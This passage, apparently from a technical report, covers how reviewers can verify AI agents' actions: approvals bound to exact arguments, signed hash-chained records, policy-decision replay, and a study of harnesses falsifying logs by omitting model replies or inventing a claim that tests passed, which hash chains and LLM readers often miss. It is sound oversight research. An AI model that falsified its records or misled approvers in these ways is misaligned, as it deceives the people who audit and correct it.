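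A storage migration destroyed the authorization server's log for email tx-31. As with tx-23, the agent's entry names no grant. It also lacks a correlation identifier, the shared number that links entries about one action across different logs. The verdict is undecidable because the missing log may have held a grant. The verdict on tx-23 differs because the server's log for that email survives.

Suppose an agent's log lists three external emails with attachments, and its signatures and hash chain are valid. The gateway recorded four such emails from the agent's account, and the server has no grant for the fourth. The fourth email violates the claim only if the agent sent it, but the account is shared, so a person may have sent it. The verdict is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent the email. The log's signatures can't resolve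 this because they cover only the entries that someone wrote.

### Why an approval must name the arguments

Suppose Alvarez had approved a request that read only "send an email". The harness could have sent the agreed file to the firm's lawyer or a different file to a newspaper, and the record of the approval would be the same. A reviewer therefore can't use that record to check compliance with any rule about who may receive what. Zhao proves a more general result. If a policy requires a person to approve certain values, and the independent records don't show that approval for some action, no sound procedure can find that every action complied, because the same records would also exist if nobody had approved those values.

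Under European payment law, the code a customer enters to authorize a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee. The customer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply this idea to agents in *Approve What, Exactly?*. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval is tied to exactly the action that the software then executes.

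Current products often fall short of this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that LangChain's interrupt function and ChatGPT Actions, among others, ask the user to approve a tool in general rather than the exact command. Kodathala and colleagues read the programming interfaces of ten programs for running agents and found none that produces an approval record a third party could verify. They could measure the link between approval and action in eight of the ten, and in four of those the action could change after a person approved it.

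The remedy is to store the complete call before requesting approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the tool's name and all its parameters when it requests approval, then resumes from the saved copy after approval. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, a gateway also puts the call into a standard form and hashes it. The approver's phone signs a value that commits to the hash, and the gateway executes only the stored call. A reviewer can then hash the call that ran and check the result against the signed value.

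An approval can name its arguments without being limited to one action. Under P-7, one grant may list several documents for the same recipient. Zhao defends this by arguing that people who must approve every action separately may start to approve automatically. Kodathala and colleagues also allow a grant to leave a field open within a signed limit, for a fixed number of uses and until a fixed time. But the reviewer needs more evidence when a grant covers several actions. If it covers five emails, the reviewer has to know how many the agent had already sent under it.

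### What the approver saw and understood

Even the approval of tx-19, which has matching records, doesn't show what Alvarez understood. Brömme likewise says that a recorded approval doesn't show that the approver understood all the consequences or that the decision was wise.

A signature may not show what the approver saw. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the approver signs with a passkey, a private key held on the phone. The passkey signs the value it receives but doesn't display what that value stands for, so the approver relies on the web page for a description. If the agent wrote that description, the approver may have agreed to something that doesn't match the action.

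Kodathala and colleagues used 15 language models as automated approvers to measure how much the description of a request matters. The models caught 30% of the harmful requests when the agent supplied the description, and 98% when trusted software generated it from the stored call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a placeholder left in the test material. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how often a human approver would catch harmful requests.

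To let a reviewer check what the approver was shown, the packet must include the displayed text and the name of the program that produced it. This evidence can't show whether the approver understood the text. Reviewers therefore can't decide whether an action met a policy requiring "informed approval" unless the policy defines "informed" by something a record can show, such as which text the person saw before signing.

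### Copies and references

A packet can include a copy of each item or refer to it by address and hash. References keep the packet small and keep confidential material in one place. But as Brömme notes, a hash supports a claim about an item only while the item is still available.

If someone deletes the item, the reviewer has a hash but nothing to compare it with. If someone overwrites it, the hash reveals the change but can't restore the earlier text. An address without a hash is worse, because a link to "the current P-7" might return version 4, and the reviewer could apply the wrong rule without noticing.

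Brömme's own sample approval record names the approver, the agent, the policy and its version, but it identifies the tool call only by the reference "tool-call-017". If the record of that call disappeared, the approval would remain valid and signed, but nobody could tell from it what the person had approved. In an example from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), the verifier cannot retrieve the source cited for a claim that an agent emailed a report, so it rejects the claim, even though the agent may have sent the report.

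Alshammari and Bahsi choose copies because, in a dispute between organizations, the original systems may be gone or controlled by one party. They also propose that the reviewer keep the public keys, the records of when each key was replaced or revoked, and the policy version. Without the old public key, a reviewer in October may be unable to check a signature made in March. Their packets still refer to earlier events. The verifier checks each reference against the earlier event's packet, so the reviewer must hold that packet too.

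A prototype was tested on 1,200 valid packets from synthetic healthcare workflows. In a separate test, it rejected all 17 cases with faulty or missing evidence. The same administrators controlled the keys for the log and its supposedly separate witness, so the tests show that the software works but not how it would perform between parties who distrust each other.

A copy of the grant can help show that an action complied, but not that it was a violation. If the packet for tx-19 included the signed grant, a reviewer could still check its recipient and hash after the server's log was gone. For tx-23 there is no grant to copy, and to show that none existed, a reviewer needs the server's log for the whole period or an extract they have reason to believe is complete.

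Operators should therefore copy into the record small items that someone else could change, such as the policy text, the arguments, the grant and the public keys. For a large attachment, the record can hold just the hash if the rule only compares hashes, as P-7 does. If the rule forbids sending personal data, the reviewer needs the file itself.

### What the packet can usually leave out

The verdict on tx-19 didn't depend on the full transcript of the agent's session or on the model's stated reasons. Kodathala and colleagues likewise leave the agent's explanation out of the data the approver signs. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a complete trajectory may expose sensitive data, while a short summary may omit evidence needed to challenge a decision. They propose different views for different readers, all linked to the same action number and source record. A person affected by an action might need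 only the action, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organization's name and a way to request a correction.

Some rules require parts of the transcript. For a rule against acting on untrusted instructions, Brömme's list includes the outside content, the instructions inside it, the agent that processed it and the actions that followed. Checking a rule about data access requires the earlier steps in order, but not necessarily the text around them. If the claim is that the agent misled a customer, the message is the action under review, so the packet must contain its exact words.

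The record rarely needs to include the model's stated reasoning. A reviewer needs it only if a policy requires the agent to give a reason, or if someone disputes what reason the agent gave. Stated reasoning doesn't establish why the model acted, and Zhu and Chang explicitly exclude hidden intent from the claims that can be settled from their records.

### Two designs compared with the list

Two preprints from June 2026 specify evidence for individual decisions in some detail. In Tallam's architecture, one central component decides what an agent may do, and four others enforce the decision on the network, in the identity system, on the machine and in the data store. For each action a, the system produces the record

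e(a) = ⟨Π, D(a), C, R, χ, μ⟩

Here Π is the whole chain of delegation, from the person who started the task to the agent that acted. D(a) is the decision, C is the set of policy clauses that produced it, and R holds the reports of the four enforcing components. χ holds identifiers that link the record to related records, and μ is the cryptographic protection.

The chain of delegation is the strongest part of this record. If K₀ is the set of permissions held by the person, and K₁ to Kₙ are the sets passed down at each step, the agent may use only the permissions that appear in all of them:

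K*(Π) = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

The record must contain the whole chain of delegation so that a reviewer can check which permissions the agent had. Suppose a manager may read finance documents, write drafts and share files outside the firm, but gives an agent only the first two permissions. Any agent further down the chain also lacks permission to share files outside the firm, even if its own configuration allows it. Permissions can also expire, so the reviewer needs the time of the decision to tell which ones were still valid.

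The six parts of the record leave out one input to the decision, the session state, which is what has happened earlier in the session. Tallam states that the same chain, action, policy and session state always give the same decision. One of Tallam's examples is a rule that may forbid an agent to send data outside the firm after it has read confidential content. If two sessions differed only in whether the agent had read such content, their records could be identical apart from the decision, so a reviewer who doubted the decision couldn't recompute it.

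This problem has partial remedies. The reviewer may be able to use the identifiers to find the earlier records, if those survive. In Tallam's worked example, the system also withdraws the agent's permission to write externally when it selects the tool for reading a finance document, and that change appears in the chain.

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, focuses on the facts. In this design, the agent can't carry out certain high-risk actions itself. It declares the action it wants to take to a central hub, which returns a random identifier for the request and a list of the facts required. The agent then collects each fact from an independent service, which signs it together with the identifier and an expiry time. Salfeld-Nebgen calls these signed statements attestations.

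In the example of putting new software into production, the facts come from a testing service, a code-review service and a security scanner. The testing service's attestation records that the tests passed, with a coverage of 94.2. The policy requires coverage of at least 80, two approvals, no unresolved review comments and no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. Before applying the policy, the hub checks every signature, identifier and expiry time and confirms that no attestation is missing. Because the hub keeps the signed attestations, a reviewer can repeat these checks later.

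A signed fact may still be false, and it may change between the check and the action. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges both limits and uses the expiry time to keep that interval short. The sample attestation identifies the request but not the software that passed the tests, so a reviewer would need the original request to know which build the result belongs to. Salfeld-Nebgen lists the type of action among the contents of every log entry, but not the action's arguments.

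| Evidence | Tallam's record | Salfeld-Nebgen's record |
|---|---|---|
| Action and arguments | Assumed, but not one of the six parts | Type of action listed, arguments not |
| Agent and person | Full chain of delegation | Not listed |
| Policy | Clauses that produced the decision | Rule applied |
| Version of the deciding program | Not listed | Not listed |
| Facts and their sources | Session state missing | Each fact signed by its source |
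| Grant | Permissions and expiry times in the chain | Code-review approvals, as a signed count |
| Order of events | Times in the chain, links to other records | Expiry times, position in the log |
| Outcome | Reports from the enforcing components | Receipt signed by the hub |

The two designs would complement each other, since Tallam's record covers authority well and Salfeld-Nebgen's covers facts well. Both take the outcome from the system that controls the action, not from the one that receives it. For the email to press@example.net, Tallam's network component could report that it let the message through, and Salfeld-Nebgen's hub could sign a receipt that the action ran. A reviewer who distrusted the operator of either system would still want a delivery record that the operator didn't write.

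## Replaying the decision step by step

Once a reviewer has the records, they can try to reach the verdict again in eight steps.

| Step | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| 1. Parse the record strictly | Two programs could read the same text as different records |
| 2. Put the record in canonical form | The reviewer can't reproduce the bytes that the signer hashed |
| 3. Obtain the signer's public key from a source the record doesn't control | The reviewer can't tell whose signature it is |
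| 4. Check the signature and the hash chain | Someone changed, removed or reordered records, or signed with a different key |
| 5. Fetch the policy and the program that applied it, and check their hashes | The reviewer would apply a different rule, or the same rule with different software |
| 6. Rebuild the inputs to the decision | The packet lacks a fact that the rule needs |
| 7. Evaluate the policy | The program stopped early or skipped part of the policy |
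| 8. Compare the result with the recorded verdict | The recorded verdict is wrong, or something in the replay differs from the original |

If any of the first seven steps fails, the reviewer has no reliable result to compare with the recorded verdict. This doesn't show that the action was forbidden, but it can't count as agreement either. If a missing key counted as agreement, an operator could get a false record accepted by deleting the key. Zhu and Chang apply the same principle to reported numbers. Their verifier must not substitute a reported result for its missing inputs.

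### Four conditions for a checkable record

Msebenzi's Internet-Draft specifies the first four steps in detail. It is an individual draft, dated 28 July 2026, and the one implementation it describes comes from the author's own organisation, Headless Oracle. A type of record belongs to the draft's "evidence.*" family only if it meets four conditions:

- The signature covers every field that affects the result of the check.
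- An independent program can reproduce the signed bytes exactly.
- The records of a session form a hash chain in which a reader can detect any removed, inserted or reordered record.
- A verifier that can't finish the check returns "unverifiable" and never reports the record as valid.

A hash chain alone can't satisfy the third condition. If someone removes the last three records from a session, the remaining ones still form a valid chain. A signed checkpoint stating the number of records would reveal the removal, but the format makes checkpoints optional.

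### Parsing and canonical form

The records are in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. Two programs can read the same JSON text differently. If a payment record contains the field "amount" twice, first as 4800 and then as 480, a lenient parser keeps the last value without warning and reports a payment of $480, while a program that kept the first would report $4,800. Similarly, many programs can't store the number 9007199254740993 exactly and silently change it to 9007199254740992, which could be someone else's account number. Msebenzi requires verifiers to reject both kinds of text before they compute any hash.

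Canonical form solves the opposite problem, in which two different texts describe the same thing. For example, these two lines describe one payment:

`{"payee": "Acme", "amount": 4800.0}`

`{"amount":4800,"payee":"Acme"}`

The two lines differ in their bytes, so their hashes would differ too. The draft relies on the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published specification that fixes the order of fields, the spacing and number formatting. The scheme converts the first line into the second and leaves the second unchanged.

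The scheme preserves differences in content, so a record whose "approval" field holds null gives a different hash from one without the field. Msebenzi therefore tells designers to omit fields that have no value. Zhu and Chang reduce rounding problems by storing money as whole numbers of a small unit, such as cents. If rounding could still move a result across a threshold, their verifier returns no verdict.

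### The key, the signature and three outcomes

A record in Msebenzi's format can include the web address of the signer's public key. In the current version, it must also contain a hash of that key. The verifier checks that the key it fetched matches this hash, then checks the signature. Msebenzi acknowledges that these checks don't stop a forger who writes an entirely new record, names their own web address in it and signs it with their own key. Unless the reviewer has fixed the expected key in advance, a valid result means only that the records are consistent with the key presented.

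The reviewer therefore needs to get the key, or its hash, from somewhere else, such as a contract with the operator. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the hub accepts signed facts only if the signatures match keys registered beforehand.

If the key's address doesn't respond, Msebenzi forbids the verifier from trying another source, because the verifier might then accept a key not named in the record. A genuine record can therefore fail verification if the operator signs it before publishing the key, or takes an old key offline while reviewers still need it.

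Once the verifier has the key, it checks the hash chain. It also recomputes a separate hash of the requested action, which for a tool call covers the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. Then it checks the signature. It stops at the first failure and returns one of three outcomes:

- VALID means that every check passed.
- INVALID means that the verifier found a key and the record failed a check against it, or that the record named an unsafe address for the key.
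- UNVERIFIABLE means that the verifier couldn't complete the recomputation.

INVALID and UNVERIFIABLE both count as failures, but Msebenzi forbids software to merge them because a rewritten record and an unreachable key call for different responses. The order of the checks undermines this distinction. If someone alters the tool call in a signed record, the hash of the requested action no longer matches, so the verifier stops before checking the signature and returns UNVERIFIABLE, as it would for an unreachable key. A reviewer who gets this outcome should therefore find out which check failed before assuming a technical fault. The format allows a verifier to report that detail alongside the outcome.

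### What a valid record leaves open

Msebenzi's draft comes with six conformance vectors, which are sample files with expected results that any conforming program must reproduce. Five are valid and contain a permitted call, a call that a rule denied, a call that the system stopped because the policy gave no answer, a chain of records, and a call whose arguments appear in an unusual order. A program must reject the sixth, in which somebody changed the action after signing. The denied and stopped calls never ran, but their records are still valid because verification produces, in Msebenzi's words, "a verdict about the record, not a permission about an action".

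The vectors are all signed with one test key, and they don't test fetching a key over the internet or replacing an old one. The bundle contains two programs that check the files, but Msebenzi concedes that these don't amount to two independent parties. Nobody has yet shown that two independently written signing programs produce identical records for the same event.

The format has a field for the authorization that preceded the action, but current software either omits the field or points it back to the record itself. A reviewer checking permissions therefore can't use it to find an earlier authorization.

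According to Msebenzi, a valid record doesn't prove which model produced the action, whether the output was correct or safe, or whether anyone received what the agent sent. The times in the record also don't prove when the action happened.

The format also lacks most of what a reviewer needs to recompute an action verdict. It can record the decision and whether a user or a configured rule made it, but it has no field for the policy's text or version. For an ordinary tool call, it stores only a hash of the arguments. A reviewer with a valid record of the $4,800 payment couldn't read the amount from it or compare the day's total with a limit. For the last four steps of the replay, the reviewer therefore needs the arguments, the policy and the other inputs from elsewhere in the packet.

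### Where the recomputation starts

The replay boundary is the point from which the reviewer recomputes. The reviewer takes everything before that point from the record.

| Taken from the record | Recomputed by the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Clock readings | Parsing of the model's output into a tool call |
| Random values | Evaluation of the policy |
| Responses from tools | Scoring, if the verdict depends on a score |
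| The model's raw output | |

In Zhu and Chang's hotel study, for example, the boundary was the seller's policy when a script controlled the seller and the recorded output when a language model did.

Many rules depend on time, so the replay must use the recorded time of the hub's decision. In Salfeld-Nebgen's software example, the signed test result expires at 12:05 UTC on 23 June 2026. A reviewer who repeated the check in October using the current time would reject the result as expired, even though it was valid when the hub accepted it. The replay also needs the random identifier that the hub gave the request, because a new identifier wouldn't match any of the signed facts.

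Calling live tools again can change the answer. Suppose the supplier had received nothing earlier in the day, so the $4,800 payment was within the $5,000 limit and went through. That evening, a reviewer checks the company's ledger and finds that the supplier has received $4,800 that day. The reviewer adds the $4,800 under review, gets $9,600 and wrongly concludes that the payment broke the rule. If the reviewer also reran the payment tool, the supplier might be paid twice. The replay is safer on a machine without access to the live tools.

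The choice of boundary also determines which errors a reviewer can find. Suppose the model writes the amount as "4,800" and the harness parses the comma as a decimal point. The policy check evaluates a payment of $4.80 and allows it, but the payment system uses the original text and pays $4,800. If the record begins with the parsed amount, the replay returns "allowed" again and the reviewer can't detect the error. A reviewer who has the raw output can repeat the parsing and notice the mistake. Replay cannot reveal a value that was already false before the boundary, so if the ledger gave the agent the wrong total, the reviewer will reproduce the same wrong verdict.

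Engineers used this division between recorded and recomputed steps long before AI agents existed. They replayed entire virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, by logging the events that might differ between runs, such as user input and hardware signals. The replay takes those events from the log and recomputes every instruction in between.

*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) adapted virtual machines so that outsiders could check software on a computer they didn't control. One example was the shooting game Counterstrike, in which each player's own computer keeps track of that player's ammunition, so the other players can't tell whether someone is cheating. The paper reports that the prototype detected several existing cheats. It worked with unmodified programs and needed no trusted hardware. A reviewer can treat the output of an agent's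 model much like a player's keystrokes, taking it from the log and recomputing what the software did next.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), an earlier system for networks whose members may not trust each other, keeps a secure record of the messages that each computer sends and receives. It guarantees that if a correct computer observes the effects of a fault, the system will eventually detect the fault and trace it to a faulty computer. It also guarantees that a correct computer can always defend itself against false accusations, which would give an honest operator a reason to keep records that others can check. The first guarantee doesn't cover faults whose effects no correct computer observes, so the system might miss an agent that secretly read a file and did nothing further.

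### Replaying the $4,800 payment

Take the payment example again, in the history where the supplier has already received $600 that day and nobody has approved the new payment. Under version 3's $5,000 limit, the recorded decision is to hold it:

$4,800 + $600 = $5,400, which is more than $5,000

The reviewer checks the record's signature and chain without any problem, then downloads the payment policy from the company's website. The website now has version 4, which raised the limit to $6,000. The reviewer gets a different result:

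$4,800 + $600 = $5,400, which is less than $6,000

The replay returns "allowed", but the recorded verdict is "held". Several differences between the replay and the original could cause this mismatch, so it does not by itself show that the company's software was faulty.

The result can depend on which time zone the program uses to count days. Suppose the company is in New York, the $600 payment went out at 10 a.m. one day in early March, and the agent requested another payment at 8 p.m. that day. In UTC, the international time standard, the request came at 1 a.m. the next day. A program that uses New York time adds the two payments together, while one that uses UTC counts them on separate days.

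| What the reviewer used | Earlier payments counted | Total | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, program and inputs | $600 | $5,400 | $5,000 | Held |
| Version 4 of the policy | $600 | $5,400 | $6,000 | Allowed |
| A program that counts days in UTC | $0 | $4,800 | $5,000 | Allowed |
| A payment list that lacks the $600 | $0 | $4,800 | $5,000 | Allowed |

The last three replays all return "allowed", so the result doesn't identify the cause. The reviewer therefore compares hashes and finds that the program and the payment list match the record, but the downloaded policy doesn't. The reviewer then obtains the policy file with the recorded hash and runs the replay again, changing nothing else. It returns "held", so the policy version explains the whole mismatch.

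If all the hashes had matched and the results still differed, the reviewer would need to check whether the program had used something outside the packet, such as the current time. If it hadn't, the recorded verdict wouldn't follow from the recorded evidence, and the reviewer could report that as a finding.

The reviewer should compare hashes even when the verdicts agree. A request for $5,700 on top of the same $600 would bring the total to $6,300, which exceeds the limit in both versions. A reviewer who used version 4 would reach the recorded verdict by applying the wrong rule. For the same reason, if the record doesn't identify the policy, the reviewer can't find it by trying old versions until one returns "held", because more than one version could return that verdict.

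Even a perfect match doesn't show that version 3 was still in force when the agent made its request.

### What policy engines log

A policy engine, such as Open Policy Agent (OPA), is a program that takes a request and a set of rules and returns a decision. According to OPA's *Decision Logs*, a log entry contains the input, the decision and the revision of the bundle, the package that contained the policy. The sample entry also contains the version of the OPA instance that made the decision.

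An entry can also include a field for responses that might differ next time, such as a web server's reply to a rule's request during evaluation. OPA's documentation gives "decision replay" as one purpose of this field. If the payment rule had fetched the earlier payments from an accounting server, the log could hold the $600. A reviewer with the right bundle could then replay the decision without contacting the server.

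An OPA log doesn't always keep enough to replay a decision. If an entry is too large to upload, OPA removes the stored responses and sends the rest. Administrators can also have OPA erase or overwrite sensitive fields. The entry then lists the affected fields, so the reviewer knows that part of the input is missing or altered. A reviewer may find it harder to notice when a filtering rule or a limit on entries per second has kept a decision out of the log.

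Cedar is an open-source policy language and engine from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to its documentation, Cedar bases its decision on the request, the policies, and data about the people and things involved. It allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. If a policy causes an error, Cedar skips it.

This treatment of errors can mislead a reviewer. In an example from Cedar's documentation, one policy lets Jane do anything with a particular photo, and another forbids anyone but the owner from viewing photos tagged "Private". The photo belongs to Kevin and has that tag, so Cedar denies Jane's request to view it. If a reviewer rebuilt the data without the photo's tags, the second policy would cause an error, Cedar would skip it, and the replay would return "Allow". Cedar would also skip a payment limit written as a "forbid" policy if the day's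 total were missing. Cedar reports errors alongside its decision, so a reviewer should treat any error as a failed replay unless the original decision came with the same error.

The reviewer also needs the same policies and data that the application gave Cedar. An application may give Cedar only those selected as relevant to a request, so running the request against all of the company's policies could produce a different answer.

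Products built on Cedar differ in how much they log. AWS's sample log entry for its Verified Permissions service contains the request, an identifier for the collection of policies and the decision. It doesn't include a policy version or any data about the user and the photo beyond their identifiers, although AWS notes that it removed some fields from its samples. The service logs these decisions only if the customer turns logging on.

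StrongDM's *Policy Evaluation and Authorization Information in Logs* describes a fuller record for an access-control product. The record includes the requests, the data used to decide them, the policies that affected the decisions and any errors. The version number in the listed fields is for the log format, so a reviewer would still have to find out what the policies said at the time.

AWS also applies Cedar to AI agents through a service called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which checks an agent's tool calls at a gateway outside the agent's code. In *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, Kanno (2025) tested a preview of the service with a $1,000 limit on refunds, in a mode that records violations without blocking them. Requests for refunds of $500 and $2,000 both went through, and their entries in the gateway's log looked the same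 apart from the amounts and identifiers. The decision to deny the larger refund appeared only in a separate trace, which didn't contain the amount. A reviewer would have needed both records to replay the decision, and would also have needed to know that "DENY" in this mode didn't block the refund.

AWS announced on 3 March 2026 that the service had left preview (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*), and it now states in its documentation that the service's metrics and logs cover every enforcement decision.

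Customers can write a policy for this service in ordinary English and have it converted into Cedar. The reviewer should replay the Cedar version, because the gateway applies that one and the two may differ. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example described as limiting refunds to "$500 or less", but its Cedar policy permits only amounts below 500. The gateway would therefore refuse a refund of exactly $500, even though the description allows it.

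## Why it matters who wrote the record

Replaying a decision can't reveal that the harness put a false input into the record. Signatures and hash chains can't either, because a program can sign a false entry as easily as a true one. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a preprint on recording agents' work, warns that a valid signature does not show that every recorded event is true or that the record covers every session.

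### What a signature commits its signer to

In security engineering, nonrepudiation means that a party can't credibly deny having done something. For an agent's action, it would mean that nobody could later credibly dispute whether the action took place, what it consisted of, or where it came in the order of events. A signature provides only part of this.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates two levels of nonrepudiation. Key-holder nonrepudiation proves that whoever held a private key produced a signature, and systems can achieve it reliably. Intent nonrepudiation would also prove that a person understood and intended the specific effect. That remains an open problem, and more cryptography can't solve it. Key-holder nonrepudiation ties the signer to a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true.

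*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a protocol for communication between agents in which a trusted core program, the kernel, holds the agent's private key, so the agent's own software can't forge a signature. The paper concludes that a valid signature on a log entry ensures that the named agent performed the recorded action. This follows only if the kernel itself observed the action. If the kernel signs whatever description the agent's software submits, a false description also gets a valid signature.

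Keita and Homan state a similar guarantee for experiments in mathematical form. An observer program that the author doesn't control writes a record R of a run, and an independent service signs it. For any record R\* with signature σ\* that an attacker might present instead,

Pr[Verify(R\*, σ\*) = 1 and R\* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

The left side is the probability that the substitute passes verification even though it differs from R. The right side adds the probabilities of forging a signature and of finding two inputs with the same hash, both practically zero. But the formula compares the substitute with the observer's record, not with what happened on the machine. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a compromised operating system can give the observer false readings, which the service would sign.

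### Sixteen frameworks and 28 false records

*Hearsay*, a preprint by Dai and colleagues, is named after the courtroom rule that a party's statement about its own conduct doesn't prove it. The researchers audited sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenHands, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. They found none. Thirteen frameworks keep nothing of the kind, and the other three keep only a log that the same software writes. One of those logs has a checksum, but the software computes that too.

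A language model did the audit and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. In a blind re-judging of that verdict, people sided with the first model, but the preprint reports no human check of the other fifteen. Human annotators also checked 33 verdicts on other properties and agreed with the model on 26, one short of the 80% threshold the researchers had set in advance, so they dropped their claims about those properties. The main finding is still easy to challenge, because a single framework with such a record would refute it and the preprint lists the exact version of the code behind each verdict.

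The researchers then tested whether a hash chain would expose a harness that writes false records. They added a hash chain to aider, a widely used coding agent, and modified aider to falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never produced, claiming that the agent had rerun the tests and that they all passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records because the harness had computed it over the false text.

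Records can also mislead by accident. SWE-agent, a harness for software research, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, the records of 19 out of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, 37 of 412 calls in total. Most of the missing calls never ran, because SWE-agent had rejected them for arriving together or containing an argument it doesn't accept. They would still matter to a reviewer checking whether the agent had tried to open a forbidden file.

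Among 365 unaltered records, the researchers found 33 with gaps that would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. The misleading records looked as complete and orderly as the rest, so a reviewer who had only the records couldn't have told them apart.

### What readers can get from one record

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could detect a false record from its contents. They ran five harnesses, all using Claude Sonnet 5, twice on each of fourteen software faults. Eight of the faults imitated real production incidents, and six came from a public benchmark. For each of the 140 runs, three language models read the record, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the final code changes. The models had to report what the agent had done, what the fault was and whether anyone had altered the record, and quote the passages supporting their answers.

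| Reader | Named the fault | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 94% | 48% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% | Not measured | Not measured |

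The records helped the models find faults. Given only the final code, no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs. But the harness's account wasn't essential. Claude still named the fault in 86% of runs when the researchers replaced that account with what the surrounding test system had captured from outside.

The models were much worse at judging what their answers were based on. The researchers counted a quoted passage as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words. This standard is lenient because it accepts tool output that the harness had filed. Even so, the models overestimated the share of their quotations that was corroborated by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. Only 16 to 22% of their quotations came from material written outside the harness. Human annotators agreed with the labels behind these figures on only 82 of 100 sampled quotations, but errors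 on that scale couldn't explain the two larger gaps.

For the question about alterations, the researchers made one change to each of 115 records. They removed an entry, rewrote one, or added one for something that never happened. A typical rewrite turned a failed test into a passed one. They refined the changes until another run of Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. The detection rates in the table therefore apply to careful alterations, and clumsy ones would probably be easier to notice.

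Gemini flagged 85% of the altered records as altered, but it also flagged 42% of the clean ones. Claude flagged about half of the altered records. For both models, the rate for altered records was about 43 points higher than the rate for clean ones, so Claude raised fewer false alarms. That makes Claude the better choice for someone who can't investigate two in every five clean records.

Omissions were hardest to detect. When asked directly whether the aider records were faithful accounts of the runs, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek did worse, calling 8 of 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both did better on the invented sentence, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11, probably because the record contained no output from the tests that the sentence mentioned. When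 asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the same sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

### Keeping a ledger outside the harness

A second writer is a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. Any harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues built a second writer that records both. A separate program logs every request to the model and every reply, along with every process that starts on the machine and every file that changes. The researchers call this log the ledger.

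They then compare the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. Anything in the ledger but not in the record is an omission. Anything in the record but not in the ledger is an invention or a rewrite. Applied to a payment agent, the comparison might look like this:

| Message | Ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks for the day's earlier payments | Present | Present | They agree |
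| Accounting tool answers | "$600" | "$0" | The record contains a changed answer |
| Model asks to pay $4,800 | Present | Missing | The record omits a request |
| Model reports that a manager approved | Missing | Present | The record contains an invented report |

A program makes the comparison, because giving the ledger to a reader hardly helped. On the 140 Claude runs, adding the ledger changed the rate at which the models named the fault by two points or less. The researchers didn't ask the models to use the ledger to look for alterations.

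Each record format needs a short rule for splitting the file into messages. Some formats also need exemptions for harmless differences, and these exemptions complicate the results. For example, the output of an agent's last tool call is often recorded but not sent back to the model, so it is missing from the ledger's copy of the model traffic.

| Records tested | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged as containing inventions or rewrites |
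|---|---|---|
| Aider, made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, each record read alone | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

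The DeepSeek runs come closest to the situation of a reviewer with an unfamiliar record, but their false-alarm rate is open to dispute. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 clean records, about a third. After reading these records, they wrote further exemptions, and the number fell to one. Most of the 37 were flagged because of the unsent final tool output, which the researchers had already exempted for one format and later exempted for two others. Extending the exemption is reasonable, but a reviewer working before the researchers added exemptions would have had 37 records to investigate.

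The researchers removed that doubt for the GPT-5.5 runs by fixing every rule and exemption before the first run. The comparison then flagged none of the 84 clean records for inventions or rewrites. It correctly reported omissions in 15 of them, where SWE-agent's tool calls were missing. To check that the rules weren't too permissive, the researchers also compared 199 clean records with the ledgers of different runs, and the program flagged every one.

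The zero applies to harnesses whose habits the researchers already knew. The rules carried over to a new model, but a reviewer with a new harness might still see something like the 37. The detection rates also come mostly from alterations the researchers made. On SWE-agent's naturally incomplete records, the omission check flagged only 15 of the 19. The 52 of 56 includes a scoring correction, because the script fixed in advance misread one harness's database and counted only three of its eight omissions as detected, instead of all eight. Dai and colleagues also tested the comparison against deliberate attempts to evade it and repaired the one gap this exposed.

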